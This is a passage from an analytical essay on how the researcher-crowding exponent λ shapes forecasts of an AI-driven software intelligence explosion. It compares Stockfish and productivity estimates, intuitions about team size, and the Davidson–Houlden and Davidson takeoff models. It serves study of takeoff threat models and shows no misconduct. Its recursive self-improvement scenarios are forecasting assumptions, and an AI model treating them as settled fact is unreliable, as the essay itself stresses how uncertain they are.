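The economy-wide estimate is almost useless for choosing λ. The range within two standard errors of 1.33 runs from about −0.3 to 3, which includes every value that forecasters have proposed. American productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that extra researchers had no effect on productivity.

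Data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program, gave a much more precise estimate. Its contributors test proposed changes on a shared platform, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day as the research input. They measured progress by converting gains in the program's chess rating into savings in computing power, with 100 rating points counting as roughly a doubling of efficiency. The pace of testing varied independently enough of the program's progress for them to estimate λ and β separately. Their estimate of λ is 0.39, with a range of about 0.23 to 0.55 at two standard errors on either side.

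They also checked whether λ helped to predict later progress. They fitted the equation to the first 80 per cent of the data, once with λ free to vary and once with λ fixed at zero, and compared the two versions on the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times more probable under the version with λ free to vary, which they regard as only a slight advantage. They chose the 80 per cent cut-off so that the fitting period would include a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions.

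An estimate of 0.39 is based on the number of tests rather than the number of people, so it may not support the low end of the forecasters' range. If testing rose and fell with all the work on the program, 0.39 is a fair estimate of λ. If testing mostly depended on how much computing power contributors had, 0.39 is closer to an exponent on experiment compute, which the AI Futures forecasters set at 0.65. In that case, it would be of little use for predicting what happens when more people or AI copies work at once.

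Contributors may also run more tests when chess programming looks promising, so busy periods could coincide with rapid progress without causing it. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but found none. Testing also grew by only 23 per cent a year, or roughly tenfold over the period, while takeoff forecasts need the exponent to hold over a thousandfold increase or more.

For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a period of years, which cannot determine λ and β by itself. They therefore began with a prior, a range of values they considered reasonable before looking at the data, and updated it on that average. The prior for λ had a median of 1 and put 90 per cent of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7.

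All four medians are above 1, but this is weak evidence that research teams become more productive per person as they grow, because the ranges remained very wide and the prior already allowed values above 1. The data narrowed β more than λ. The lower ends of the ranges are more informative, because they rose from 0.08 in the prior to between 0.22 and 0.39. A modeller who accepts the prior and the author counts should doubt values as low as the thesis's 0.02 to 0.13.

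The difference between the computer vision estimates is especially informative because Besiroglu worked on both, and both used author counts as the research input. The thesis measured progress by benchmark scores, while the later work measured how much less computing power a system needed to reach the same performance. The statistical methods also differed. If such choices can move an estimate from about 0.1 to above 1, an exponent from a single study of a field should not carry much weight, however precise it looks.

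Erdil and colleagues argue that a measure of research input should at least predict progress better than assuming that the input has no effect, and report that most measures fail this test. The wrong measure can also bias the estimate of λ. For example, if a change in the law makes it easier to file patents, filings could double while research carries on as before. A modeller who used patents as the input would find that progress hardly responded to the apparent increase and would estimate a very low λ. Leaving out an input can instead make the estimate too high. Experiment compute grew along with the number of machine learning researchers, so a modeller who leaves it out may attribute to the researchers progress that came from more computers.

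### A thousand researchers against one

Other forecasters have relied on intuition about research teams. In early 2025 Greenblatt used 0.7 in a rough calculation of whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of hardware. Davidson replied that 0.4 was a better median and that there was little evidence to determine the value, but understood Besiroglu to see some evidence for values as low as 0.2.

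Greenblatt objected that an exponent of 0.4 has an implausible consequence. Since 1,000^0.4 is about 16, a thousand researchers and engineers of average skill at a company like OpenAI would achieve no more than one of them working at 16 times normal speed. At 0.2, one of them working at four times normal speed would match all thousand. The exponent applies to people of equal skill, so the fast researcher has to be an average one. Greenblatt found it just about conceivable that the company's best researcher could compete with the whole staff at 16 times normal speed.

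The same exponent, 0.4, looks much more reasonable for a smaller increase in researchers. It makes a thousand researchers worth a hundred working 2.5 times faster, which Greenblatt thought was about right. Greenblatt put 0.4 at roughly the 15th percentile of plausible values for the full comparison with one researcher. For the increases that forecasts are likely to involve, Greenblatt's median was about 0.55, with 0.4 also quite plausible.

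Both intuitions can be right if the exponent falls as teams grow. Suppose 1,000 researchers do as much as one researcher working at 45 times normal speed, which gives an average exponent of 0.55. If the exponent between 100 and 1,000 researchers is 0.4, it has to average about 0.63 between 1 and 100. Early recruits would add a lot because each can take on a separate part of the work, while later ones would be more likely to duplicate something or wait for a colleague.

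This weakens Greenblatt's objection to 0.4 as a value for takeoff models. These models start with a company that already employs hundreds or thousands of researchers and estimate the effect of adding many more, so they don't depend on what one researcher could achieve alone. The comparison between 100 and 1,000 researchers is closer to what the models estimate, and 0.4 is plausible for that comparison. If the exponent keeps falling at larger scales, even 0.4 could be too high for millions of AI copies.

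The exchange also left some doubt about whether Davidson's 0.4 was λ or the product λα. Greenblatt meant only the loss from having people work in parallel, and wondered whether Davidson's figure also included the effect of limited compute. If it did, 0.4 would be the product, and Greenblatt's labour share (α) of about 0.6 would make λ about 0.67, close to the 0.7 that Davidson seemed to be rejecting. Later that year Davidson and Houlden published a λ of 0.6 and a product of 0.3, one on each side of 0.4.

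These comparisons are hard to check, because nobody has seen a researcher think 16 times faster than normal. But they translate an abstract exponent into a claim that people who have worked in large research teams can judge. They work best for ruling out extreme values. The claim that a thousand researchers only match one person at four times normal speed conflicts with the experience of anyone who has seen a large laboratory at work. But nobody could choose between exponents of 0.5 and 0.6 by intuition, since that means judging whether a thousand researchers match one person at 32 times normal speed or at 63.

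### Slower companies

In another thought experiment, Davidson and Houlden ask how much slower progress would be if the leading AI companies had 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. Anyone who thinks progress would slow dramatically should also expect a large speed-up from 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times faster. They conclude that the effect would be large but do not derive a number from the thought experiment.

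Greenblatt and Lifland developed this idea in a discussion of imaginary "slow corporations", where they used an exponent of 0.4 as a harsh case. Davidson had offered the same value as a median a few months earlier. A harsh case helps test whether a conclusion depends on an optimistic exponent.

Davidson and Houlden's formula for the initial speed-up applies λ only to the number of researchers. With a labour share of 0.5, the slower company would make progress 11 times more slowly at a λ of 0.4 and 18 times more slowly at 0.7. Most of the slowdown comes from slower thinking, which has no crowding penalty in the formula. The thought experiment can therefore support the view that automation would speed up research a great deal, but it is a poor way to choose λ, because few people could say with confidence whether such a company would be 11 or 18 times slower.

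### What researchers' guesses imply

Researchers have not guessed λ directly, but some have guessed how much full automation would speed up their work. A modeller who knows the labour share can turn these guesses into values of λ by solving Davidson and Houlden's formula for the initial speed-up:

**λ = log(speed-up) / (α × log 30) − 1**

With a labour share of 0.5, the tenfold overall speed-up from the survey that Davidson and Houlden cite corresponds to a λ of 0.35. The respondents' separate estimates of each source of gain give a 28-fold speed-up, or a λ of 0.96. Researchers interviewed separately for the forecasting project AI 2027 said they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. The AI 2027 forecasters combined this with other assumptions to get a 21-fold speed-up, or a λ of 0.79.

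These values cover most of the possible range, and changing the wording of a question moved the answer from strong crowding to almost none. They also depend heavily on the labour share. The tenfold guess implies a λ of 0.69 if the labour share is 0.4 instead of 0.5, and 0.13 if it is 0.6. The researchers were describing the combined effect of crowding, compute limits and faster thinking, so a single number cannot show how much each contributed.

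### Choosing a value

No single piece of evidence is strong enough to settle the value of λ. A modeller who wants λ to represent only crowding within one AI company, and accounts for experiment compute separately, could reasonably use about 0.5 and test values from 0.3 to 0.7. The Stockfish estimate and Greenblatt's comparisons both fit within this range.

Values below 0.2 come mostly from studies of whole fields or economies, where falling quality and rivalry between firms add to the loss, so they may suit a model of worldwide research better than a model of one company. Values near 1 need an argument that AI copies would coordinate far better than people do. They might, but none of the estimates so far comes from teams of AI researchers. A modeller whose exponent also covers the labour share should multiply the whole range by that share. A share of 0.5 gives 0.15 to 0.35, almost the same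 as Kwa's range.

Better evidence would have to come from the AI companies. Greenblatt has suggested that Epoch AI collect their figures on staff numbers, experiment compute and algorithmic improvements, and publish only the resulting estimates to keep the companies' data private, but thought the companies were unlikely to agree. Even if they did, several years of smooth growth in all three would present the same problem as the American productivity data. Data from a company whose research staff suddenly doubled or halved while its compute stayed the same would be more informative, though the change in the pace of algorithmic improvement would measure the product λα, not λ alone.

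## What to hold fixed when the exponent is varied

Modellers normally choose λ and the difficulty exponent, β, together so that the law of motion reproduces past progress. If a forecaster varies λ over a range such as 0.3 to 0.7 to see how much the forecast changes, and leaves every other number alone, the equation no longer matches the past. Adjusting β to restore the match cancels most of the effect on the forecast. Two people can therefore test the same range and disagree about whether λ matters, because one held β fixed and the other adjusted it.

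### Why steady trends give only a ratio

Suppose that research input and software have both grown at constant percentage rates for many years. The left-hand side of the law of motion is the growth rate of software, which has not changed. The right-hand side contains R^λ × S^(−β), so that product cannot have changed either. More research input has pushed it up every year, and the growing difficulty of finding improvements has pushed it down by exactly as much:

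**λ × growth rate of research input = β × growth rate of software**

Rearranging gives:

**λ/β = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research input**

If research input doubles every year and software doubles twice a year, λ/β is 2. These trends fit a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.3, because the extra input multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.6, or 1.52, each year, while two doublings of software divide it by 2^(0.3 × 2), which is also 1.52. They also fit a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.15, where both factors are 1.23, and a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, where both are 2. All three pairs produce the same two straight lines on a logarithmic chart, so more data from the same steady trend could not distinguish them.

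American productivity data show the same thing. Between 1948 and 2014 productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year while research input grew by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27. The fit by Erdil and colleagues that left λ so uncertain was little more precise for β, which it put at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. But among the versions of the fit in which λ was positive, the ratio λ/β had a median of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.06.

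Computer vision gives a similar result from much less data. The 90 per cent range for λ covers a factor of 21, but the range for λ/β, from 0.8 to 2.4, covers a factor of only three.

If research input is L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labour and C is experiment compute, its growth rate is a weighted average of theirs, and the returns to software research, r, are α times λ/β rather than λ/β itself. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applies this to AI laboratories, putting annual growth at about 0.85 for labour, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for software, and giving compute a weight of two thirds. Research input then grows at 1.15, so λ/β is about 0.96, which the post calculates without a separate value for λ. With compute fixed, only labour's one-third weight counts, and r falls to 0.32.

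Newer models still rely on the same identity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits software progress into getting more research from a given amount of compute and doing a larger share of research tasks. But it still expresses each part of its condition for runaway growth as an observed growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input.

### When the trends are not steady

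Dividing one growth rate by the other works only if the field has settled into steady growth, which the Stockfish chess program had not. Its software efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.4. The full statistical fit gives 0.83, which is about a third as much and below the threshold of 1.

The gap exists because a team of constant size also makes progress. Early in a project, when little research has accumulated, the same people can multiply the total several times over in a few more years. Simple division attributes all of the resulting improvement to team growth. The error is larger when λ is low, because team growth then contributes less.

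The law of motion also implies how long the error lasts. The gap between a field's current growth rate and its steady one shrinks at a rate equal to λ times the growth rate of research input. At Stockfish's values, the gap halves in about eight years, and the data cover only eleven. In computer vision, the number of authors doubled roughly every 13 months, so the gap would halve in under two years if λ were 0.6 and in under four if it were 0.3. The computer vision data cover ten years. Simple division gives 1.45 for that field, and the more careful method gives a median of 1.44.

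A forecaster with smooth data can therefore estimate the ratio reliably but not λ. With uneven data like Stockfish's, a forecaster may be able to estimate both, but only by fitting the whole equation.

### Two ways to change λ

For most AI research the data are smooth, so a modeller who changes λ has to decide what happens to the ratio. Davidson and Houlden use central values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give an r of 1.2. Suppose a sceptic thinks λ should be 0.3.

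One option is to keep r at 1.2. Since r = λα/β, β must then fall to 0.125. A sceptic who takes this option claims that researchers crowd one another more than Davidson and Houlden believed and, to stay consistent with past progress, that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly.

The other option is to keep β at 0.25, in which case r falls to 0.6. This is a much larger claim, because halving λ/β from 2.4 to 1.2 implies that software should have grown only half as fast, relative to research input, as under the original values. If the original values fitted the historical trends, the new ones do not, and the sceptic needs a reason to think that the trends were wrong or no longer apply.

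### How Davidson and Houlden handle it

Davidson and Houlden keep r and let β move. They write p for the product λα, which makes β equal to p/r, and substitute both into the factor 2^(β−λα) by which each doubling time changes:

**next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))**

The sign of the exponent depends only on r, and p affects only its size. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the one before if p is 0.3, and 0.983 times as long if p is 0.15.

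The simulation starts from a recent doubling time of three months, divided by the initial speed-up. To represent physical limits on how good software can get, Davidson and Houlden subtract a constant from r after each doubling, so r reaches zero at the limit. They run the model many times, drawing each parameter from a range, with equal probability for equal proportional changes.

| Parameter | Range | Median |
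|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| Returns to software research, r, at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| p, the product λα | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 to 16 | 11 |

In 57 per cent of runs, at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. These figures are based on the assumption that software has accounted for half of recent progress. Achieving three years of AI progress through software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software improvement, or 24 doublings.

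The case for holding r fixed depends on where its value comes from. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it by judgement. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI systems more capable, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger computers on which to find easy improvements, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as software advances. None of these steps explicitly uses λ.

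They anticipate the objection that a modeller should draw β and λα independently, instead of r and p, because β and λα are more basic. They reply that the best available evidence is about r, since it comes from comparing the growth of research output with the growth of research input. If that evidence shows that r is 2 and a run draws a high p, β must also be high for the run to match the evidence.

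Independent draws of r and p imply values of β from 0.04 to 1.5. A modeller who drew β from that range independently of p would get values of r from 0.1 to about 14, far wider than any range in the evidence. This is a good reason to draw r and p independently, as Davidson and Houlden do. They are tentative about the method and accept that a more sophisticated one is possible, but expect it to make little difference compared with the uncertainty in the parameter values.

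Two variants of the model support their view that p matters less than the other parameters. In one, developers must use part of each software improvement to shorten their training runs as progress accelerates. This shrinks the exponent in the doubling rule in either direction, much as a lower p would, and it moved the two headline probabilities by no more than two percentage points. The other variant starts the simulation before full automation, with a median r of 1.7 instead of 1.2 and limits a thousand times further away. It raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32 per cent. Because this variant changes several things at once, the increase does not isolate the effect of r, but r can clearly change the tails of the forecast.

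### Ten doublings, three ways

A smaller calculation isolates the effect of λ by estimating how long software takes to double ten times, a 1,024-fold improvement, after AI fully automates AI research. At the recent rate of one doubling every three months, this would take two and a half years. The calculation holds the labour share at 0.5 and assumes software can improve without limit.

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, the total is a geometric sum:

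**time for ten doublings = T × (1 + q + q² + … + q⁹) = T × (1 − q¹⁰)/(1 − q)**

With a speed-up of 8, T is 3/8 of a month (0.375 months), or about eleven days. At the central values, q is 2^(−0.05), or 0.966. The first three doublings take 0.375, 0.362 and 0.350 months, the tenth takes 0.27 months, and all ten together take 3.2 months.

The table repeats the sum for λ at 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The first three rows keep r at 1.2, so β changes with λ. The next three keep β at 0.25, so r changes. The last three also keep β at 0.25, but use the initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden's formula gives for each λ when the exponent applies only to the number of copies.

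| What stays fixed | λ | β | r | Speed-up | First doubling (months) | q | Ten doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r and speed-up | 0.3 | 0.125 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.983 | 3.5 |
| r and speed-up | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.966 | 3.2 |
| r and speed-up | 1 | 0.417 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.944 | 2.9 |
| β and speed-up | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.375 | 1.072 | 5.2 |
| β and speed-up | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.966 | 3.2 |
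| β and speed-up | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.841 | 1.9 |
| β only | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.33 | 1.072 | 4.6 |
| β only | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.966 | 1.7 |
| β only | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.841 | 0.5 |

With r and the speed-up fixed, raising λ from 0.3 (severe crowding) to 1 (no crowding) shortens the ten doublings from 3.5 months to 2.9 months. With β fixed instead, the same change makes the process 2.7 times as fast. If the speed-up also responds to λ, the process becomes almost nine times as fast.

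The initial speed-up accounts for more of that last difference than the choice between r and β does. A modeller who kept r at 1.2 but recalculated the speed-up would get about 3.0, 1.7 and 0.8 months, nearly a fourfold range. How much λ matters therefore depends on where the speed-up came from. Researchers' guesses about the effect of full automation are direct evidence about the speed-up, so a modeller who relies on them has no reason to change it along with λ, but a modeller who calculates it from the formula does.

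### The threshold at 0.5

With r at 1.2, progress accelerates at every value of λ, because r alone decides the matter. With β fixed, acceleration depends on λ. The condition is that λα is greater than β, so with α at 0.5 and β at 0.25:

**λ > 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5**

With λ at exactly 0.5, every doubling takes eleven days, and ten doublings take 3.75 months. With λ at 0.3, the tenth doubling takes three weeks, almost twice as long as the first. With λ at 1, the tenth takes just over two days. If software could improve without limit, the model would reach infinitely good software after 11 months with λ at 0.6 and after 2.4 months with λ at 1, but would never reach it with λ at 0.3.

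The threshold of 0.5 is uncertain, so λ may be less decisive than a threshold in the middle of the plausible range suggests. It depends on a β of 0.25, which nobody measured. That figure is Davidson and Houlden's median p of 0.3 divided by their median r of 1.2, so the threshold is a ratio of two rough medians, their central λ of 0.6 and their central r of 1.2. If r were 1, the threshold would be 0.6. Across their whole range for r, with their central λ held at 0.6, it runs from 0.17 to 1.5.

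### What limits on software do to the differences

Software becomes infinite only because the calculation leaves out physical limits, and adding them changes the comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that software can double 48 more times before reaching its limit, and that r falls in equal steps to zero over those doublings, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. The speed-up is 8 throughout. The table shows how many doublings software completes in the first year.

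| What stays fixed at the start | Limit on software | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | None | 46 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| r = 1.2 | 48 doublings | 28 | 27 | 25 |
| β = 0.25 | None | 17 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| β = 0.25 | 48 doublings | 15 | 27 | 43 |

When r starts at 1.2, the limit removes most of the effect of λ. With these numbers r falls to 1 after eight doublings, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last. A higher λ makes progress faster during the first eight doublings but slows it more sharply afterwards, and the two effects nearly cancel. Twenty doublings take 7.3 months at a λ of 0.3, 7.0 months at 0.6 and 6.8 months at 1. Without a limit they would take 6.4, 5.5 and 4.6 months. By the end of the year the effect of λ has reversed, and AI researchers have made slightly more progress at a λ of 0.3, where they crowd one another most,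 than at 1, where they do not crowd one another at all.

Worse crowding can help in this comparison because r is held fixed. A lower λ with the same r means a lower β, so researchers lose less as improvements become harder to find, and late in the process that matters more than crowding does.

When β starts at 0.25, the limit makes progress finite at the two higher values of λ, but a large gap remains. Over the first year the model produces 15 doublings at a λ of 0.3 and 43 at a λ of 1, or a little under two years of overall AI progress against more than five. The limit does not narrow the gap in the time software takes to reach a given level. From the lowest λ to the highest, ten doublings take 5.5, 3.4 and 2.0 months, much the same as before, and twenty take 23, 7.0 and 2.5 months. The limit caps how far an explosion can go, which matters most for the fastest cases, but the slow case gains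 little ground until the fast ones have nearly reached the limit.

A limit further away would weaken these effects, and a different path towards it could too. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily, but say this could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early, if most of the remaining improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. In that case, the rows without a limit would be a better guide for most of the takeoff.

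### Which choice suits which state of knowledge

The two procedures answer different questions about λ, and the choice between them depends on what the modeller is unsure of.

Someone who does not know how much human researchers have crowded one another should keep r fixed, because past trends provide evidence about r that does not depend on λ. Davidson and Houlden are in this position, which is the usual one in takeoff modelling. With r fixed, λ has little effect on the pace of progress after automation, although it can still matter a great deal through its effect on the initial speed-up.

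Someone who thinks that λ will change when AI takes over research should keep β fixed. Human researchers produced the historical trends, so the r in those trends reflects human crowding. AI copies might crowd one another more or less than people do, but that wouldn't change how hard the remaining software improvements are to find, so r changes in proportion to λ. If human research had a λ of 0.5 and an r of 1.2, AI researchers with a λ of 0.7 would have an r of about 1.7. With a λ of 0.4, their r would be 0.96, just below 1, so progress would slow.

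This second procedure needs a λ for people as well as one for AI, because the trends yield a β only once the human λ is set. Keeping β at 0.25 throughout a sweep assumes that human research had a λ of 0.6. If the true figure was 0.4, an r of 1.2 implies a β of 0.167, and the threshold for acceleration drops from 0.5 to 0.33. The procedure is therefore to choose a λ for past research, use the trends to find the matching β, and only then vary λ for AI.

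Anyone who skips the first step and borrows a β from a field where researchers have estimated it directly would need to convert it, because β depends on the units of software. The Stockfish estimate is 0.48, and Epoch AI gives that program more weight than the other fields because its data are the best. Davidson and Houlden count one doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, so converting a β from efficiency to their units halves it, and 0.48 becomes 0.24. The match with 0.25 is probably a coincidence, since the conversion is a guess about language models and not about chess engines. Without the conversion, the threshold for λ would be 0.95 instead of about 0.5, and almost any crowding would stop progress from accelerating.

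The main objection to keeping r fixed is that its value may be wrong, and that separating it from λ hides this. Computer vision is only one part of AI research, and counting paper authors is a crude way to measure effort. The adjustment for compute also depends heavily on judgement. In Davidson and Houlden's own equation, if experiment compute has grown as fast as the number of researchers and the labour share is 0.5, researchers account for only half of the measured ratio. That would cut their estimate from 4 to 2. They cut it to 3, arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that the number a company can afford has not risen. If they had cut it to 2, their later adjustments would have brought r to about 0.8 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow from the start whatever the value of λ.

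The historical r also depends partly on λ. Where growth has not been steady, simple division overstates r by more when λ is low, as with Stockfish. A forecaster who tests a λ of 0.3 but keeps an r from simple division may therefore be using too high a value. The error is probably small in computer vision, where research effort has grown quickly, but it may be larger elsewhere. Fitting the whole equation at each value of λ would give a matching r for each. This is better than either shortcut where there are enough data to do it.

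Trammell raises another problem with relying on past trends. If there is a ceiling on how much work can usefully be done in parallel, a historical ratio below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs. But a ratio above 1 is no longer enough to show that one would happen, because the outcome also depends on how quickly new technology raises the ceiling, which neither r nor β measures.

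## Varying the exponent in Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 model, unlike Davidson and Houlden's simulation, mostly covers the years before AI fully automates AI research, when money, new chips and human researchers still drive much of the progress. Cutting the exponent λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by only two to five years. The exponent matters much more to what the model implies about software once AI does all the research, and that effect depends on another parameter, whose value is disputed.

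### From 20 per cent of tasks to all of them

Davidson measures progress by the effective compute used in training, which doubles if developers use twice the computing power or if better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. The model assumes that developers could have used 2020 algorithms to train AI able to do every cognitive task, given enough computing power, and that later research only reduces the amount they need. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which gives the reasoning behind the model, puts the median requirement with 2020 algorithms at 10^36 arithmetic operations. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24.

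Takeoff in this model runs from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Developers must also have enough computing power to run a replacement for every worker on those tasks. Davidson calls the 20 per cent starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could account for 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy. Workers receive about half of the world's yearly output of $100 trillion, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

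To estimate how long takeoff lasts, Davidson divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the stronger AI than the weaker one. The best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, although Davidson considers anything from one factor of ten to eight plausible. The speed is the sum of three growth rates:

**growth of effective compute = growth of spending on training + growth of computation per dollar + growth of software**

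### Where the exponent enters

The parallelism exponent, λ, appears in the last two terms but not in the first. The model raises research input to this power, 0.7 by default, before adding it to the running totals for hardware and software. Each doubling of the software running total then brings 1.25 doublings of software. Davidson calls the 1.25 the returns to software research, but it is not the same as the r of later models.

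Spending on training runs depends mainly on investors. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that impressive demonstrations persuade them to pay for bigger runs, so AI improves faster even if computing gets no cheaper. Davidson represents this as a "wake-up" date, which was still in the future when his report came out in January 2023. After wake-up, spending on the largest training run multiplies by about 2.6 each year (a continuously compounded rate of 97 per cent) while that run takes up a rising share of the world's AI chips. When the share can rise no further, spending multiplies by about 1.25 each year (22 per cent, continuously compounded), the rate at which the world makes more chips.

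In a simple version of the model without any AI automation, Davidson estimates that effective compute grows by 0.7 factors of ten a year at first and by 0.4 later. Spending contributes 0.42 factors of ten a year at first and 0.1 later, so hardware and software research must supply about 0.3 a year in both phases. λ affects only this 0.3. Growth averages about 0.5 factors of ten a year over the whole gap, so effective compute takes eight years to grow by four factors of ten.

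The exponent also affects spending indirectly. If research goes faster, AI automates more of the economy sooner, and the economy grows faster. Davidson adds that extra growth to the growth rate of spending, so if the world economy grew by 5 per cent a year instead of 3, spending on chips would grow by 24 per cent instead of 22.

### Lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1

Epoch AI programmed the model and put it online with a playground where users can change its inputs (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). Kannegieter thought Davidson's source supported an exponent much lower than 0.7, and used the playground to test 0.1. This moved the date of full automation from 2040 to 2045, with every other input at its best-guess value.

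Kokotajlo repeated the test with other inputs and found a smaller delay, of two years on the playground's aggressive settings and three on his preferred ones. Kannegieter agreed that the delay depends on the settings and said it is even longer on the conservative ones, but defended using the best-guess settings as a way to isolate a single variable.

The delay is shorter on the aggressive settings but larger in proportion to the wait. Those settings reach full automation in 2027 with λ at 0.7, so a two-year delay lengthens the wait, counted from 2023, from four years to six, or by 50 per cent. On the best-guess settings the wait grows from 17 years to 22, or by about 30 per cent. Kokotajlo, who had worked with the model since its release, had not realised how sensitive it was to λ.

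An exponent of 0.1 is more extreme than any value forecasters have proposed for crowding alone, and is well below the range from 0.3 to 1. These tests are therefore better evidence of how far the exponent could move the model's dates than of how far it is likely to move them.

The tests also measure when full automation arrives, not how long takeoff lasts, and in this model the two can move in opposite directions. A smaller gap between the weaker and the stronger AI shortens takeoff but delays full automation, because systems that could speed up research appear later. Lowering λ delays full automation and lengthens takeoff, because it slows research both before and during takeoff. Some of Kannegieter's five years therefore fall before AI can do 20 per cent of tasks, and only the rest lengthen takeoff.

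The 2040 date is now mainly of historical interest. It depended heavily on the 10^36 operations that Davidson thought training would require. Soon after the model came out, Kokotajlo lowered that figure to 3 × 10^29, cut the gap from four orders of magnitude to two and doubled the returns to software research. With these changes, the model forecast that AI would do 32 per cent of AI research tasks in 2026 and that runaway growth would begin in mid-2028. Together they moved the forecast more than twice as far as cutting λ to 0.1 did. Newer models also put automation well before 2040. Kwa's model, from February 2026, forecasts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032, a narrower milestone than automating all cognitive work.

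### Why the dates move so little

If research input grows steadily, the running total eventually grows at λ times the input's growth rate, so cutting the exponent λ from 0.7 to 0.1 eventually makes hardware and software progress seven times slower. But a total that has been growing quickly slows down only gradually, as with the Stockfish data, so an exponent of 0.1 need not delay full automation by decades.

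A rough calculation based on Davidson's simple version shows how much difference this makes. It assumes that research input grows by 20 per cent a year, close to the 17 per cent Davidson assumes for human investment in hardware research, and that research starts at its observed pace of 0.3 factors of ten a year whatever the value of λ. Spending grows quickly for the first 2.7 years, the length of the fast phase implied by Davidson's average speed. With λ at 0.7, the running total keeps growing at 14 per cent a year. With λ at 0.1, its growth slows towards 2 per cent a year, but takes nine years to fall even to 7 per cent. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow by four factors of ten.

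| λ | Years to cross the gap without AI automation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.6 |
| 0.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.7 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 7.0 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 adds two and a half years. If research slowed in proportion to λ from the first day, the same change would lengthen the crossing from 6 years to 14. The small delays in the playground are closer to the first result, as expected for a simulation that starts from the observed pace of progress.

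The calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which the full model includes. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, a more careful treatment of human investment and its bottlenecks lengthens the best-guess takeoff from 8 years to 12, and adding AI automation then shortens it to 5.

Automation also makes λ matter more. As AI takes over research tasks, research input grows with effective compute instead of the number of people, and Davidson expects effective compute to grow by about 100 per cent a year during this period. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts the yearly growth of serial-equivalent input from 14 per cent to 6 per cent if research input grows by 20 per cent a year, and from 70 per cent to 30 per cent if it grows by 100 per cent.

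However, λ does not change the point at which AI overtakes human investment as a source of growth, because it applies to the whole research input and so reduces both contributions by the same proportion. In hardware research, Davidson assigns 30 per cent of the work to physical equipment and 70 per cent to cognitive tasks. If AI does a fraction f of those tasks, it adds 0.7 × f × 100 per cent to the growth of research input, which exceeds the 17 per cent from human investment once f passes about a quarter. In spending, equipment does half of the work and human investment contributes 22 per cent, so AI overtakes it only at about 45 per cent automation. Investors' decisions therefore matter most until roughly half of the economy is automated, and λ affects this period only indirectly.

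### How other inputs compare

Davidson considered the computation needed for full automation and the size of the gap more important than λ. The *Takeoff speeds report* ranks them first and second among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reader's detailed critique of the report, calls the gap probably the most important input. At Davidson's average speed of 0.5 factors of ten a year, a gap of one factor of ten takes 2 years to cross and a gap of eight takes 16, so the plausible range for the gap changes the crossing time eightfold. Changing λ from 1 to 0.3 in the calculation above lengthens the crossing by about 35 per cent.

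Epoch AI also ran the full model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges that Davidson thought plausible. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth longer than 12.5 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date for full automation of 2045, compared with 2043 in the Open Philanthropy summary. The two accounts of the model differ by 0.7 years on median takeoff, nearly as much as the rough calculation gives for moving λ from 0.7 to 0.5.

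### The threshold at 0.8

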